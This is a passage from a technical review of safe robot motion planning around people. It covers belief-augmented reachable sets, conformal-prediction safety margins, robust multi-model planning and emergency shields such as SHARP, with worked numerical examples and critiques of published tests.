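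The equation follows from the rule that a joint state is reachable at time τ if some allowed action leads to it from a joint state that was reachable Δt earlier. V(τ, z) is therefore the smallest value of V(τ − Δt, z − f(z, u)Δt) over the allowed actions. For a short step, this is roughly V(τ − Δt, z) minus Δt times the largest value of ∇V · f, which gives the equation as Δt shrinks to zero.

The full reachable set is a useful check. If the person may take any heading and the robot ignores the belief, the maximum is the walking speed v times the length of the gradient. For a starting ball of radius r, the solution is V = |x| − r − vτ, which is zero or negative inside a disc of radius r + vτ, the same disc as before widened by r. The belief-augmented version adds the belief as a coordinate and restricts the maximum to U(z). Bansal and colleagues solve it on a grid with the existing Level Set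 Toolbox software.

### Why the prediction has to carry the belief forward

A simpler method would use the current belief to work out the allowed actions over the whole horizon. Ratner points out that this would describe a person who picks a goal again at every step, so the second step need not be consistent with the first.

Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in both goals and δ = 0.1. (The numbers for the two-goal room in this section are calculated, assuming the goals are far enough away that their directions stay at 45 degrees to the left and right, unless the text says otherwise.) If the person heads straight at g₁ for two observations, the belief in g₁ rises to 0.98, and the density of a turn straight towards g₂ falls from 0.29 to 0.08. This is below δ, so the prediction leaves that turn out. With a frozen belief, the density would stay at 0.29, and the robot would have to avoid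 places that only someone who keeps changing their mind would reach.

Freezing the belief can also make the set too small. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to g₁, the person is walking straight to g₂, and δ = 0.2. The allowed headings then reach only 21 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If that limit applied for two seconds, the person would end up half a metre outside the predicted set.

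If the prediction updates the belief at each predicted step, it includes a path on which the person first heads 21 degrees to the right. That lowers the belief in g₁ to 0.78, which allows a second heading of up to 32 degrees. The second step lowers the belief to 0.46, and from the third step the person may walk straight at g₂. This predicted path runs about 4 centimetres from the person's real one at ten observations a second, and the gap would be about 39 centimetres at one observation a second. Ratner describes the same effect in simulation, where moving away from g₁ remains likely enough to be included, so the predicted set gradually extends towards g₂.

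### Choosing δ

With goals at 45 degrees to either side, the straight-ahead direction has a density of 0.31 per radian under both observation models, so its density in the mixture is 0.31 whatever the robot believes about the person's goal. A δ of 0.2 therefore doesn't rule it out, even if the robot is certain of g₁. The direction of a goal that the robot considers unlikely is more easily ruled out.

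| Belief in g₁ | Density of a heading straight at g₂ | Headings kept at δ = 0.1 | Headings kept at δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 107° left to 107° right | 78° left to 78° right |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 120° left to 71° right | 99° left to 29° right |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 123° left to 50° right | 103° left to 21° right |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 126° left to 37° right | 106° left to 17° right |

If the robot assigns probability 0.9 to the wrong goal, it still predicts possible movement towards the true goal at δ = 0.1 but rules it out at δ = 0.2. Bansal and colleagues show a similar change for a starting belief of 0.8 in g₁. Their predicted set spreads towards both goals at δ = 0.1, but at a high δ the positions and beliefs drift towards g₁ because the allowed actions keep reinforcing the initial belief.

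If δ is below about 0.069, the robot keeps the direction of g₂ in its set even when it is certain of g₁, because the model for g₁ alone gives that heading enough density. A designer who worries about wrong priors can therefore set δ below this value in this room, but that makes the set larger.

A very high threshold δ can exclude the direct line to each goal. When the belief is split evenly between the two goals, the density is 0.31 straight ahead and 0.29 toward each goal, so a δ of 0.3 keeps only the headings within 35 degrees of straight ahead. Above 0.31, the predicted set is empty. The designer has to check the threshold against the mixtures that can occur, because a value that is safe for one observation model may be useless for another.

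Someone walking straight ahead also becomes less protected as they approach the goals. If the goals are 4 metres ahead and 4 metres to either side, their directions swing outwards as the person advances. After 1.8 metres, or three seconds, the goals are 61 degrees from straight ahead, and the density of walking straight ahead falls below 0.2. It falls below 0.1 only after 3.4 metres. People who turn round are harder to protect, because when the goals are far away, walking directly backwards has a density of about 0.006 under either goal, so even a δ of 0.02 excludes it.

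δ is not an error rate. If the model is exactly right and the belief is even, a person still takes a heading outside the allowed range in about 9 per cent of steps at δ = 0.1 and 23 per cent at δ = 0.2. Most of these steps do not take the person out of the predicted positions, because the set includes people who hold an extreme allowed heading throughout, while real deviations to the left and right largely cancel. But the threshold does not translate directly into a probability that the person will stay inside the set.

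### The guarantee and its condition

Bansal and colleagues state a guarantee for a belief that is inaccurate but still separates likely actions from unlikely ones. Let λ* be the true parameter value and z the current joint state. The condition is that, for every action u,

if P(u | x; λ*) ≥ δ, then p(u | z) ≥ δ

The condition requires every action that is likely under the true parameter to be likely under the robot's belief too, though the belief may get the exact probabilities wrong. The paper states without proof that, if the condition holds, the predicted set contains every position the person can reach by a sequence of actions that are each at least δ-likely.

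The condition is demanding if taken literally. Suppose the person is going to g₂ and δ = 0.1. A heading 126 degrees to the right of straight ahead has a density of 0.1 under g₂ and almost zero under g₁. If the robot considers both goals equally likely, the heading's density in the mixture is only 0.05, which is below δ. For any δ above about 0.006, the mixture density also falls below δ at the outer edge of the likely headings, unless the robot is certain of g₂. A person walking to g₂ will seldom take such headings, so the failure may not matter much in practice, but the formal guarantee does not apply.

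The published condition also covers only the belief at the time of the prediction, which is not enough because the method recalculates the allowed actions from every later belief. For example, suppose the person only ever heads within 90 degrees of straight ahead, the belief is even and δ = 0.1. Every such heading has a density of at least 0.15 in the mixture, so the condition holds at the start.

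The person is going to g₂ but first walks around something on the floor, heading 36 degrees to the left for three observations. This heading has a density just above 0.1 under g₂, so it counts as δ-likely. The robot's belief in g₁ rises to 0.99. The person then turns straight towards g₂. This is the most likely heading under the true goal, but its density in the mixture is now 0.07, so the prediction excludes it. The predicted set is therefore missing a sequence in which every action was δ-likely under the true goal. The error is small here, because the set still allows a turn of up to 37 degrees to the right instead of 45.

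The condition must therefore hold at every joint state the person may pass through. If it does, the guarantee follows step by step, since each allowed action leads to another joint state in the set, where the next action is also allowed.

A designer can guarantee that some actions are never ruled out, even if the prior is wrong. If an action has a density of at least δ under every modelled parameter value, it also has at least δ under any mixture of them, so no initial or later belief over those values can rule it out. In the two-goal room, this covers all headings within 52 degrees of straight ahead at δ = 0.05, within 36 degrees at δ = 0.1 and within 16 degrees at δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.05, these headings include the direct line to each goal.

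The guarantee doesn't cover someone walking to an unlisted window, because there is no λ* for that goal. That person is protected only because the listed goals happen to give enough probability density to the headings they take.

### Tests with people walking to unmodelled goals

In Bansal and colleagues' simulation of a person walking midway between the two modelled goals, the Bayesian robot hit the person. A second robot, which started from the same even belief but used the belief-augmented set, kept clear because the positions straight ahead of the person stayed in the set even at δ = 0.2.

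Bajcsy describes how the team repeated the scenario with a real person and a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot. The robot's goal lay behind the person's starting point, so the two had to pass each other. The robot could drive at up to 0.6 metres per second and kept replanning six-second paths. With the Bayesian predictor, it predicted that the person would turn towards one of the goals, and it collided with them. With the full reachable set, it avoided the person but left the test area. With the belief-augmented set, it corrected its course early and reached its goal without a collision. The test covers one encounter, chosen because the Bayesian model handles it badly, so it can't be used to estimate a collision rate.

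Ratner reports broader simulated tests, from joint work with Bajcsy, Bansal and others. The team gave both predictors two goals and an assumed spread of 45 degrees, set δ to 0.02, and set the Bayesian predictor's threshold ε to keep the most likely 98 per cent of its distribution. They counted a prediction as accurate at a given moment only if the person's true path stayed inside it for the whole horizon. They measured conservatism as the share of the full reachable set that the prediction covered. The full set scores 100 per cent on both accuracy and conservatism.

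- In the test of varied optimality, the person walked to a listed goal with one of five levels of scatter, from none to a standard deviation of 180 degrees, and from seven random starting points at each level. The belief-augmented set stayed highly accurate at all five levels. It took up about 45 per cent of the full reachable set, roughly twice as much as the Bayesian prediction.
- In the test of unmodelled goals, the person walked in a straight line to one of seven goals missing from the model, some close to a listed goal and some far from both.
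- In the test of unmodelled obstacles, the person walked to g₂ but had to go around one of seven round or rectangular obstacles that the robot did not know about.

In the last two tests, the accuracy of the Bayesian prediction fell further as the person's path departed more from the model, while the belief-augmented set remained relatively accurate. Ratner also reports that as the person walked around an obstacle, the belief in g₁ rose sharply and the Bayesian prediction concentrated on the way to g₁, although the person was going to g₂. The belief-augmented set contained the person's true path.

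These results support the method, but a set twice as large would contain more paths whatever rule produced it. The tests do not include a Bayesian prediction widened to the same size, for example with a larger spread or a lower ε, so they do not show how much of the accuracy comes from treating likely actions as equal rather than from the extra area.

The 45 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with δ = 0.02 if δ is a density per radian. With distant goals, that threshold would leave at least three quarters of the full reachable set. Some of the difference may arise because the goals were close, or the team may have applied δ to the probability of each heading on a discrete grid, which would make the threshold stricter. A designer would need to check the units before reusing the value.

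### How much room the robot gives up

If a walker's full reachable set covers 4.5 square metres after two seconds, 45 per cent of it is about 2 square metres, which a robot passing one person in a room can usually go around. In a crowd with one person per square metre, placed at random, sets reduced to 45 per cent of their full size would cover about 40 per cent of the floor after one second and 87 per cent after two, compared with 68 and 99 per cent for the full sets. The robot could plan slightly further ahead, but the freezing robot problem would remain.

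The set also contains no probabilities, which Bansal and colleagues acknowledge is a drawback for some applications. A planner that limits the probability of collision to 1 per cent, as Fisac and colleagues' does, cannot use the set directly. If every path crosses the set, the robot cannot distinguish the person's probable positions from barely possible ones.

### More goals, more people and computing cost

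Bansal and colleagues present a large reduction in computation as one of the method's main advantages. According to Bajcsy, the computation grows linearly with the length of the horizon but exponentially with the number of parameter values, because each extra value adds a dimension to the belief. With 50 grid points per dimension, two goals need 125,000 points, three need about 6 million and five need about 16 billion. Ratner's hallway test of adaptive model sets had 20 goals, which would require a 21-dimensional grid, too large for any computer to store.

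The stronger argument for the belief-augmented set is that it tolerates wrong models. Its speed advantage over Bayesian prediction is smaller than it looks. Bajcsy's Bayesian predictor is slow for people who may change goals because it sums over every sequence of goals. But the person's next position and next goal depend only on the current ones, so a robot can instead keep one probability for each pair of position and goal and update all the pairs at every step. This gives the same prediction, and the computation grows only in proportion to the horizon.

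Later research offers some ways to handle more dimensions. One is to compute a small bank of reachable sets in advance, each for a different belief, and switch between them. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* describes any such bank as too conservative and uses the neural network described earlier instead.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, offers another way to handle the growth in dimensions. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes methods that learn an approximate value function together with the robot's control policy, including for robots that rely on cameras or laser scanners. *CrossSafe* (2026) also cites this approach as a response to the problem. These methods find the states from which a robot can still avoid failure. Predicting a person and a belief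 together is a different problem, although the equations are similar. A learned solution is also approximate, so if it makes the set of predicted states slightly too small, the person may step into space that the exact method would have kept clear.

Accounting for people's reactions to the robot adds further dimensions. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) models the positions of the robot and the person together in one game. The robot tries to reach its goal safely, while a virtual adversary chooses the person's actions to stop it. The game can represent how one side's movement affects the other's options, which the belief-augmented set leaves out.

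Bajcsy's proposed next steps are to handle several people at once, study how comfortable people feel near such a robot, and combine the method with model confidence. Another chapter of the thesis applies a related combination to a simulated robot car merging into a roundabout. The car shrinks the set of states it treats as unsafe when the other driver appears to make room, and returns to the full set when that driver stops behaving as the model describes.

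## Safety margins that do not depend on the model's probabilities

The belief-augmented reachable set still relies on the human model, whose densities determine which human actions the robot rules out. A robot can instead base its safety margin on the size of its past prediction errors, or on limits on how a person can move. The probabilities in the human model can then be wrong without making the margin too small, but each approach needs its own assumption about people.

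### Enlarging a prediction by its past errors

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a record of past errors into a margin for the next prediction. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use it to plan paths around pedestrians. The designer sets aside K recorded walks, called calibration trajectories, that played no part in building the predictor. For each of them, the robot predicts the person's position at a given future time and measures the distance to the true position. With these errors sorted from the smallest, R₁, to the largest, R_K, the margin is

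C = R_p, with p = (K + 1)(1 − α) rounded up

where α is the accepted chance of a miss. The robot then keeps outside a circle of radius C around each predicted position.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new person comes from the same population as the recorded ones, their error is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is among the p smallest is therefore at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument doesn't use λ, β or the shape of any distribution, so it holds even if the observation model is badly wrong, although a worse model produces larger errors and a wider circle.

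The margin has to hold at every future step of a path, so Lindemann and colleagues split the accepted chance of a miss equally among the steps. For 95 per cent coverage over 20 steps, α is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 at each step. The record contains only K errors, so the rank p cannot exceed K, which means K must be at least (1 − α)/α = 399. With exactly 399 trajectories, the margin at each step is the largest error on record, so a single unusual recording can determine it. With 2,000 trajectories, the margin is the fifth-largest error.

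Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, avoid the split. They divide each error by a typical error for that moment and score each calibration trajectory by its largest ratio. One quantile of these scores then covers all the chosen moments together. By the same formula, 95 per cent coverage needs only 19 trajectories, however many steps there are. With so few, the margin again depends on the trajectory with the largest score. Kim and colleagues tested this on falling objects, not on people.

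A margin of the right size may still have an awkward shape. Suppose the robot in the two-goal room is undecided and predicts the average of the two routes. After two seconds, that point is 0.85 metres straight ahead, and a person walking straight to either goal is 0.85 metres to one side of it. A circle centred on that point and large enough to include both possible positions covers about 2.3 square metres, half the area of the full reachable set, whereas the two predicted clouds covered 0.6. The circle does include a person walking to the unlisted window, who is 35 centimetres from its centre.

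### Two simulated tests

In the first test by Lindemann and colleagues, a robot crossed a scene with three pedestrians whose movements came from a crowd simulator. The team calibrated the margins on 2,000 trajectories, for 95 per cent coverage over 20 steps (2.5 seconds). The pedestrians stayed inside all the circles in 498 of 500 new trajectories (99.6 per cent). The margins were wider than necessary, probably because the equal split adds up the chances of a miss at each step, while real misses tend to occur together. Replanning at every step with fresh predictions recovered some of the lost efficiency, lowering the average penalty for the robot's movement to 367, from 414 when it followed a single plan from the start.

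The second test, in the driving simulator CARLA, put a self-driving car at a junction with four pedestrians. The car broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs, and the method allows up to five. The result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it because the team loosened the method in three ways. They divided the allowed 5 per cent among 30 steps although a run had 60, used the smallest of the margins calculated for each look-ahead time, and let the planner enter the margin at a penalty when it found no other path.

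In both tests, the pedestrians followed stored trajectories and couldn't respond to the robot. The theorem also assumes that the planner finds a path outside the circles at every step. This is hard to ensure in a crowd, where wide margins can leave the robot unable to move.

### People whom an average leaves out

Coverage of 95 per cent is an average over people. Suppose that 3 in 100 people in the two-goal room walk to the window, and that the robot's prediction misses them by 77 centimetres and everyone else by at most 35. A margin of 35 centimetres is then enough for 95 per cent coverage, even though it covers none of the people who walk to the window. If the designer asks for 99 per cent, the margin grows to 77 centimetres for everyone, including the 97 per cent who don't need it.

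Separate margins for different groups reduce this problem if the robot can recognise the group in time. In the nuScenes test described earlier, a simple predictor made larger errors for turning vehicles, so a 90 per cent margin calibrated on vehicles going straight would be too small for more than a tenth of turning vehicles. That margin is about 20 metres, which is also far too wide for most roads, so calibration can't make up for a poor predictor.

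In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) adjust the safety margin to how unfamiliar a movement looks. Their network predicts the positions of a person's joints over the next 25 frames. They compute a number κ from the network's internal features, which is close to 1 for movements like those in the training data and higher for unfamiliar ones. They widen the predicted spread by κ, then set the final margins by conformal calibration on 512 short recordings.

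On Human3.6M, a standard set of indoor motion recordings, the 10% of cases with the highest κ had 1.79 times the average error, so κ picks out many of the harder cases. An optional version of SPARC calibrates separate margins for different ranges of κ. But κ is low after an ordinary-looking start, and the person can still do something unexpected.

Across nine combinations of dataset and test procedure, SPARC gave the best probability densities of the 18 methods in the main comparison. Among the methods that produced calibrated margins, it also had the best average rank for keeping them narrow. Its average rank for position error was 4.39, worse than the best simple predictor's 2.22.

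SPARC's 95 per cent coverage applies to each coordinate of each joint at each moment. For a body with 20 joints, 25 frames make 1,500 intervals, of which 75 on average will miss the true value. A robot arm that has to avoid the whole body needs a probability that all the intervals hold at once, for which SPARC offers a separate, trajectory-level version. SPARC draws its calibration and test recordings at random from the same datasets, so the two sets resemble each other by design. The evaluation involved no robot or planner, and therefore doesn't show whether the margins prevent collisions.

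### When the robot's plan changes how people move

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two planners and describes conformal prediction as a foundation for "provably safe" motion planning. Proofs based on calibration hold only if the new errors are exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that the order of all these errors carries no information. A different building, a different time of day or the robot itself can break this condition.

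Suppose the designer records people in a room without a robot and finds that a 35-centimetre margin is enough. The robot then plans to pass behind someone walking at 0.6 metres per second, two seconds from now. The person notices the robot and stops. After two seconds they are 1.2 metres behind where they would have been if they had kept walking, possibly in the robot's path. The margin does not allow for this because nobody in the recordings was reacting to a robot.

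Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not change how people move. They consider this roughly true for a car that drives cautiously and in a socially acceptable way. For small departures from this assumption, they suggest robust conformal prediction, which keeps its coverage for every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the distribution behind the recorded data.

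One such distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. If the robot's plan can cause a change of 3 percentage points, the designer has to use a 98 per cent margin to be sure of 95 per cent coverage. At 5 points, no finite margin is enough, because the shift alone can account for the whole accepted chance of a miss. If the designer splits that chance evenly over 20 steps, a shift of a quarter of a point is enough to rule out a finite margin. The designer can't tell how large the shift will be from recordings made without the robot.

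Another reply is to adjust the margin while the robot is moving. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, replace the fixed α in the quantile formula with a level α_t that changes after each observation:

α_t+1 = α_t + η(α − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the latest position fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the level adjusts. A miss lowers the level and widens the margin, while each success narrows the margin slightly. The robot measures these errors during the current encounter, so it needs no earlier recordings.

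The guarantee holds even if people react to the robot, but it applies only to average coverage over time. After T updates, that average is at least 1 − α − (α₀ + η)/(Tη), where α₀ is the starting level. With α, α₀ and η all set to 0.05, this lower bound is 91 per cent after 50 updates, which take five seconds at ten updates a second.

The misses can also happen in a row. Forty successes in a row raise α_t from 0.05 to 0.15, which narrows the margin. The next four predictions can then all miss before α_t falls below zero and the robot switches to a margin based on the largest physically possible error. Someone who walks steadily for four seconds and then turns towards the robot could cause such a run of misses.

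Dixit and colleagues prove this only for predictions one step ahead. Their planner ran 20 times a second, so one step lasted 0.05 seconds, in which a slow walker moves 3 centimetres. They calculate margins for later steps in the same way, using the errors of earlier predictions, but these margins have no guarantee. Their safety theorem also assumes that the planner always finds a path.

In their simulations, a drone had to avoid a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each setting. At α = 0.025, the planner found feasible paths in 83.8 per cent of runs and avoided the frisbee in 99.2 per cent of those. With the extended Kalman filter, a standard Gaussian method, it found paths in 97.1 per cent of runs and avoided the frisbee in all of those. The adaptive margins let the drone pass closer to the frisbee, but sudden changes in their size left it without a path more often. A frisbee doesn't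 respond to a drone, so the test doesn't cover the reactions that motivated the method.

A designer can also collect errors while the robot moves among people under its own planner. The data then include people's reactions, but only to that planner with its current margins. If the designer widens the margin in response to the new data, the robot will take different paths, and people may react differently again. Testing a fixed planner avoids this problem. If 59 independent encounters pass without a miss, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such encounters would produce one. The result applies to similar people and places, and the designer must test again after any change to the planner.

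Kim and colleagues assume that the objects move independently of the robot's choices, so their guarantee does not cover movements the robot causes. They say that covering these would need either predictions that depend on the robot's actions or cautious limits on the effects of those actions.

### Plans that are safe for every remaining model

A robot can avoid measuring errors by keeping every human model that the observations have not contradicted and looking for a plan that is safe under all of them. Bayes' rule, by contrast, lowers a model's probability whenever another fits better.

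In the two-goal room, suppose each goal's model rules out only headings more than 60 degrees off the direct line to that goal. Someone walking straight to the window is 45 degrees off both lines, so both models allow the person's true heading. With a limit of 30 degrees, the first observed heading contradicts both models. The robot can then detect that its list of goals is wrong and switch to the full reachable set, whereas a Bayesian robot would still split all its probability between the two goals.

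In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) developed a method of this kind for a robot that helps a person put on a jacket. They model the person's next hand movement as an unknown function of the positions of the hand and the robot. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions, gives a range that contains the true function with high probability. From this range, the robot calculates ellipsoids that should contain the hand's future positions and velocities. Crowe (2021) gives a simplified example in *Researchers develop human-aware motion planning algorithm*, where the person might move either up or down while being dressed and the robot looks for a movement that is safe in both cases.

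A dressing robot has to work so close to the arm that avoiding all contact could freeze it. Li and colleagues therefore count a movement as safe if it either avoids a collision or keeps the impact below a limit. They calculate the impact as

(e + 1) × relative speed / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

where m_R and m_H are the masses of the robot and the person, and e describes how strongly they bounce apart. The impact is proportional to the relative speed, so the robot can stay close if it moves slowly or along with the arm. In a simulation and in real dressing tests, this definition let the robot work more efficiently than avoiding contact altogether.

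The guarantee covers the whole operation, so small risks at single steps cannot add up to a large one. Because the model takes the robot's position as an input, the guarantee can also cover how the person reacts to where the robot is.

The method relies on strict assumptions about how people behave. The same two positions must always lead to the same next movement, and the movement must vary smoothly with position. The person must also stay safe and within the modelled workspace once the robot has stopped. A tired person may break the first assumption by lowering an arm from a position where they earlier held it up, and someone who flinches may break the smoothness assumption. The ellipsoids can then miss the arm, and the stated probability no longer applies. Wider limits would include more people but would slow the robot or leave it without a plan.

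### Emergency controllers that override the planner

An emergency controller, often called a shield, lets any planner drive the robot until the next action could make a collision unavoidable. The designer first computes a safe set Ω of joint states of the robot and the person. From every state in Ω, a fallback manoeuvre must be able to keep the robot in Ω whatever the person does within fixed limits. At each step, the controller applies this rule:

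- It allows the planned action if the next state stays in Ω for every action the person could take.
- Otherwise, it carries out the fallback manoeuvre.

The limits describe what a person can do rather than what they are likely to do, so a wrong belief about the person's goals cannot make the set too small. The robot only has to keep an escape route open, so it gives up less space than it would by avoiding the full reachable set over several seconds.

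If people can move faster than the robot, no manoeuvre can keep them from reaching it in a closed room. The quadcopter that Fisac and colleagues used, for example, had a top speed of 0.25 metres per second, about a sixth of a brisk walking pace. In such cases the designer has to settle for a weaker goal, such as stopping the robot before anyone reaches it.

Suppose a robot drives at 0.6 metres per second and needs one second and 30 centimetres to stop. The distance at which it must start braking depends on the top speed the designer assumes for a person coming towards it. The calculated values below show this distance and what happens when the person moves faster than assumed.

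| Assumed top speed of the person | Distance at which the robot must brake | Robot's speed at contact if the person walks at 1.5 m/s | Robot's speed at contact if the person runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.9 m | 0.32 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.3 m | 0.19 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.8 m | 0 | 0.29 m/s |
| 3.0 m/s | 3.3 m | 0 | 0 |

If a person moves faster than assumed, the robot is still moving at contact, though more slowly than if it had not braked. To protect a runner, the robot would have to brake whenever a person is within 3.3 metres. In a room 3.66 metres wide, that would stop it almost any time someone is there.

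Safe sets also take a long time to compute. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks in advance to approximate them. The networks learn only how far to shrink the obstacle-free space to allow for the robot's dynamics, so an approximation error can't place a known obstacle inside the safe set. The set can still wrongly include a state from which the robot can't avoid a collision, and even an exact set ensures safety only if the assumed models of motion are correct.

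Some shields use predictions instead of fixed limits. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds its shield from adaptive conformal margins. This shield takes up less space, but the coverage of its margins holds only on average over time.

Kim and colleagues' method checks whether a backup manoeuvre would avoid falling objects, using calibrated predictions of their positions, and end in a safe state. In simulation, their four-legged robot stayed safe in 99.3 per cent of runs, compared with 43.3 per cent for a shield that used only the objects' current positions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration, so most of the gain may come from predicting the fall at all.

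### A planner that anticipates the override

A planner that ignores the shield may keep choosing actions that trigger it, so the robot repeatedly brakes or swerves abruptly and loses time. *SHARP* (Shielding-Aware Robust Planning; Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) has the planner account for these interruptions.

The planner predicts the other driver with a noisily rational model and keeps a joint belief over the driver's intended lane and the model confidence β. It simulates a tree of possible futures with at most 70 states and updates the belief along each branch. Wherever a planned action would trigger the shield, the planner counts the cost of the emergency manoeuvre instead of that action's cost. In one highway run, the car stayed behind a driver who was about to change lanes and overtook once there was room, without triggering the shield.

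Hu and colleagues tested SHARP on 50 recorded human trajectories on a highway and 50 at a junction, all from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They compared it with a planner that had the same shield and predictions, and a penalty for coming too close, but didn't anticipate the shield's overrides. SHARP reduced the planner's own objective, which measures how poor a drive is, by at least 16 per cent on average in every scenario. It also did better in 50 highway runs with a simulated driver who reacted to the car, although its model assumes that people don't react.

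Because the human model affects only the choice among actions that the shield allows, a wrong observation model or prior should reduce efficiency but not safety, provided the driver stays within the limits. However, the extra overrides can cause harm in traffic. Unnecessary hard braking can lead to a rear-end collision, as in the Zoox motorcycle crash, and a safe set computed for the car ahead doesn't protect anyone behind.

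The results measure cost and how often the shield took over, so they give no evidence about a driver who exceeds the assumed limits. The shield also needs accurate measurements of both vehicles, which Hu and colleagues say is often unrealistic. The computation grows exponentially with the number of people.

A designer can recover more efficiency by tightening the limits when a person seems predictable. The simulated car in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* does this, but its safety then depends again on the belief, and therefore on the prior.
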